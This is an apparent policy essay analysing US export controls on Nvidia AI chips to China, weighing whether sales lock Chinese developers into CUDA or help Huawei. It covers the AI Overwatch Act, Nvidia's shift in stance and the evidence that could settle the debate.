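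After the reversals over the H20 and H200, a Chinese company would struggle to believe that the chance of another is below 5 per cent. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with, and calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Each reversal raises p, so when the US uses its leverage, it gives Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American technology.

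Proponents reasonably reply that the Chinese government and Chinese companies want different things. The government has wanted independence from American chips for years, and further sales can hardly change that. But a company with enough Nvidia chips will probably assign its best engineers to building models rather than porting software. Prices on the unofficial market support this view of what companies want. As AI agents take over more of the porting, however, preparing to switch chips takes less of a company's engineering time.

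For now, the leverage is greatest in training, where Chinese chips are hardest to use. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. His remark suggests that Chinese companies still depend on American chips. Critics of sales can also cite it as evidence that denying access works in the short term.

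### Markets outside China

Proponents also argue that if Huawei has the Chinese market to itself, it can use the income and experience to sell a complete package of chips, software and models to other countries, whose developers might then learn CANN instead of CUDA.

Huawei currently has few chips to export. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 output, those chips would have less than 0.4 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year, and customers in China would have to wait longer. Such exports could matter to a country that the United States had refused to supply, but they could not make CANN a common platform abroad.

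While the shortage lasts, keeping Nvidia out of China also does little to increase Huawei's exports. The case for selling chips abroad will be stronger if China's memory production grows as forecast and Huawei has chips to spare around 2028.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, thinks selling chips to China could hurt American companies' business in other countries. He expects a "new Chinese stack" that combines Nvidia's chips with Chinese cloud services and Chinese models. A hospital in Brazil could then pay Alibaba for a service that runs on CUDA. Keeping developers on CUDA would protect Nvidia's position but might help the competitors of American cloud and AI companies.

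Industry groups make a separate argument about trust. In September 2026, several groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked Congress not to require tracking of exported chips. They wrote that even the impression of greater US government control over American technology does harm. Chatham House gives this concern some independent support by advising US-aligned countries to be careful about depending on AI systems they do not control.

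The trust argument is more convincing for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil than for China, because Chinese officials distrust American chips anyway. But a buyer that wants to avoid American control has few alternatives while Huawei is short of chips. The United States could also keep selling freely to countries like Malaysia and Brazil without selling to China.

### The AI Overwatch Act and Nvidia's new position

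Congress is close to limiting the policy by law. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, and it includes provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

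The ban might not change sales much at first. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and his administration never granted Nvidia's request to sell them. The ban would mainly make it harder for future presidents to loosen the rules. American policy would be more predictable, but presidents would have less to offer in negotiations, and the fourth step of the argument depends on using chips to bargain.

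If the act became law at the end of 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. Huawei will probably be short of memory for much of that time, so the United States would give up few opportunities to displace Huawei's chips. It would give up more if Congress extended the ban after the shortage ended.

An earlier bill of this kind, the Gain AI Act, would have given American customers the chance to buy AI chips before any went to China. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to keep it out of that year's defence bill. Banks said at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million opposing the act.

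Nvidia now takes a softer line. In a statement on 30 November 2026, it said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on which chips companies may export to countries of concern and in what quantities. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* adds that Nvidia supports legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis. Three days later, Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

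Nvidia's change of position is weak evidence about whether the lock-in argument was correct. The company had a financial reason to make the argument, and it changed position while it was under investigation and about to face hostile questions in Congress. Concessions had also become less of a threat to its revenue. In July, Nvidia warned that the proposed law on remote access could have "a material impact on our business". In November, Kress said that the new BIS rule on the same subject would not affect total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

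### Evidence that would settle the argument

The most direct measure would be the share of new Chinese models whose developers write code for CANN before they write it for CUDA. Support for CANN on release day does not show which version came first, because a company can prepare both in advance. Researchers could compare the dates on which working code for each platform appeared and record which chips were used for pre-training. They would need to weight the results by compute so that hundreds of small models did not outweigh one large model such as V4.

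Companies' documents will not supply all of this information, since many do not name the hardware they used. A model's published weights may reveal it. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models and interpreted them as signs of training on Blackwell chips. If other researchers confirm the method and develop a version for Ascend, they could track the move away from Nvidia without relying on announcements, though they still could not tell from the weights which version of the code came first.

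Researchers could use the limited H200 deliveries to test whether access slows porting. They could compare companies that received about 10,000 chips with similar companies that received none, and measure how quickly each group got its next model working on Ascend. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because the Chinese government chose who could import the chips and many of these companies also rent Nvidia hardware abroad.

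The best evidence that Nvidia's sales in China displace Huawei's would be unsold Ascend chips. If Huawei had stock left over or cut its prices as imports of Nvidia's chips rose, Nvidia would be taking its customers. As long as Huawei has a waiting list, Nvidia's sales mostly add to China's computing power. Outside China, it would help to know why each buyer chose Ascends. Purchases by companies that could have bought Nvidia's chips would show that Huawei had become a real competitor. If the buyers had failed to get an American licence, their purchases would support Nvidia's warning that export controls create customers for its rivals.
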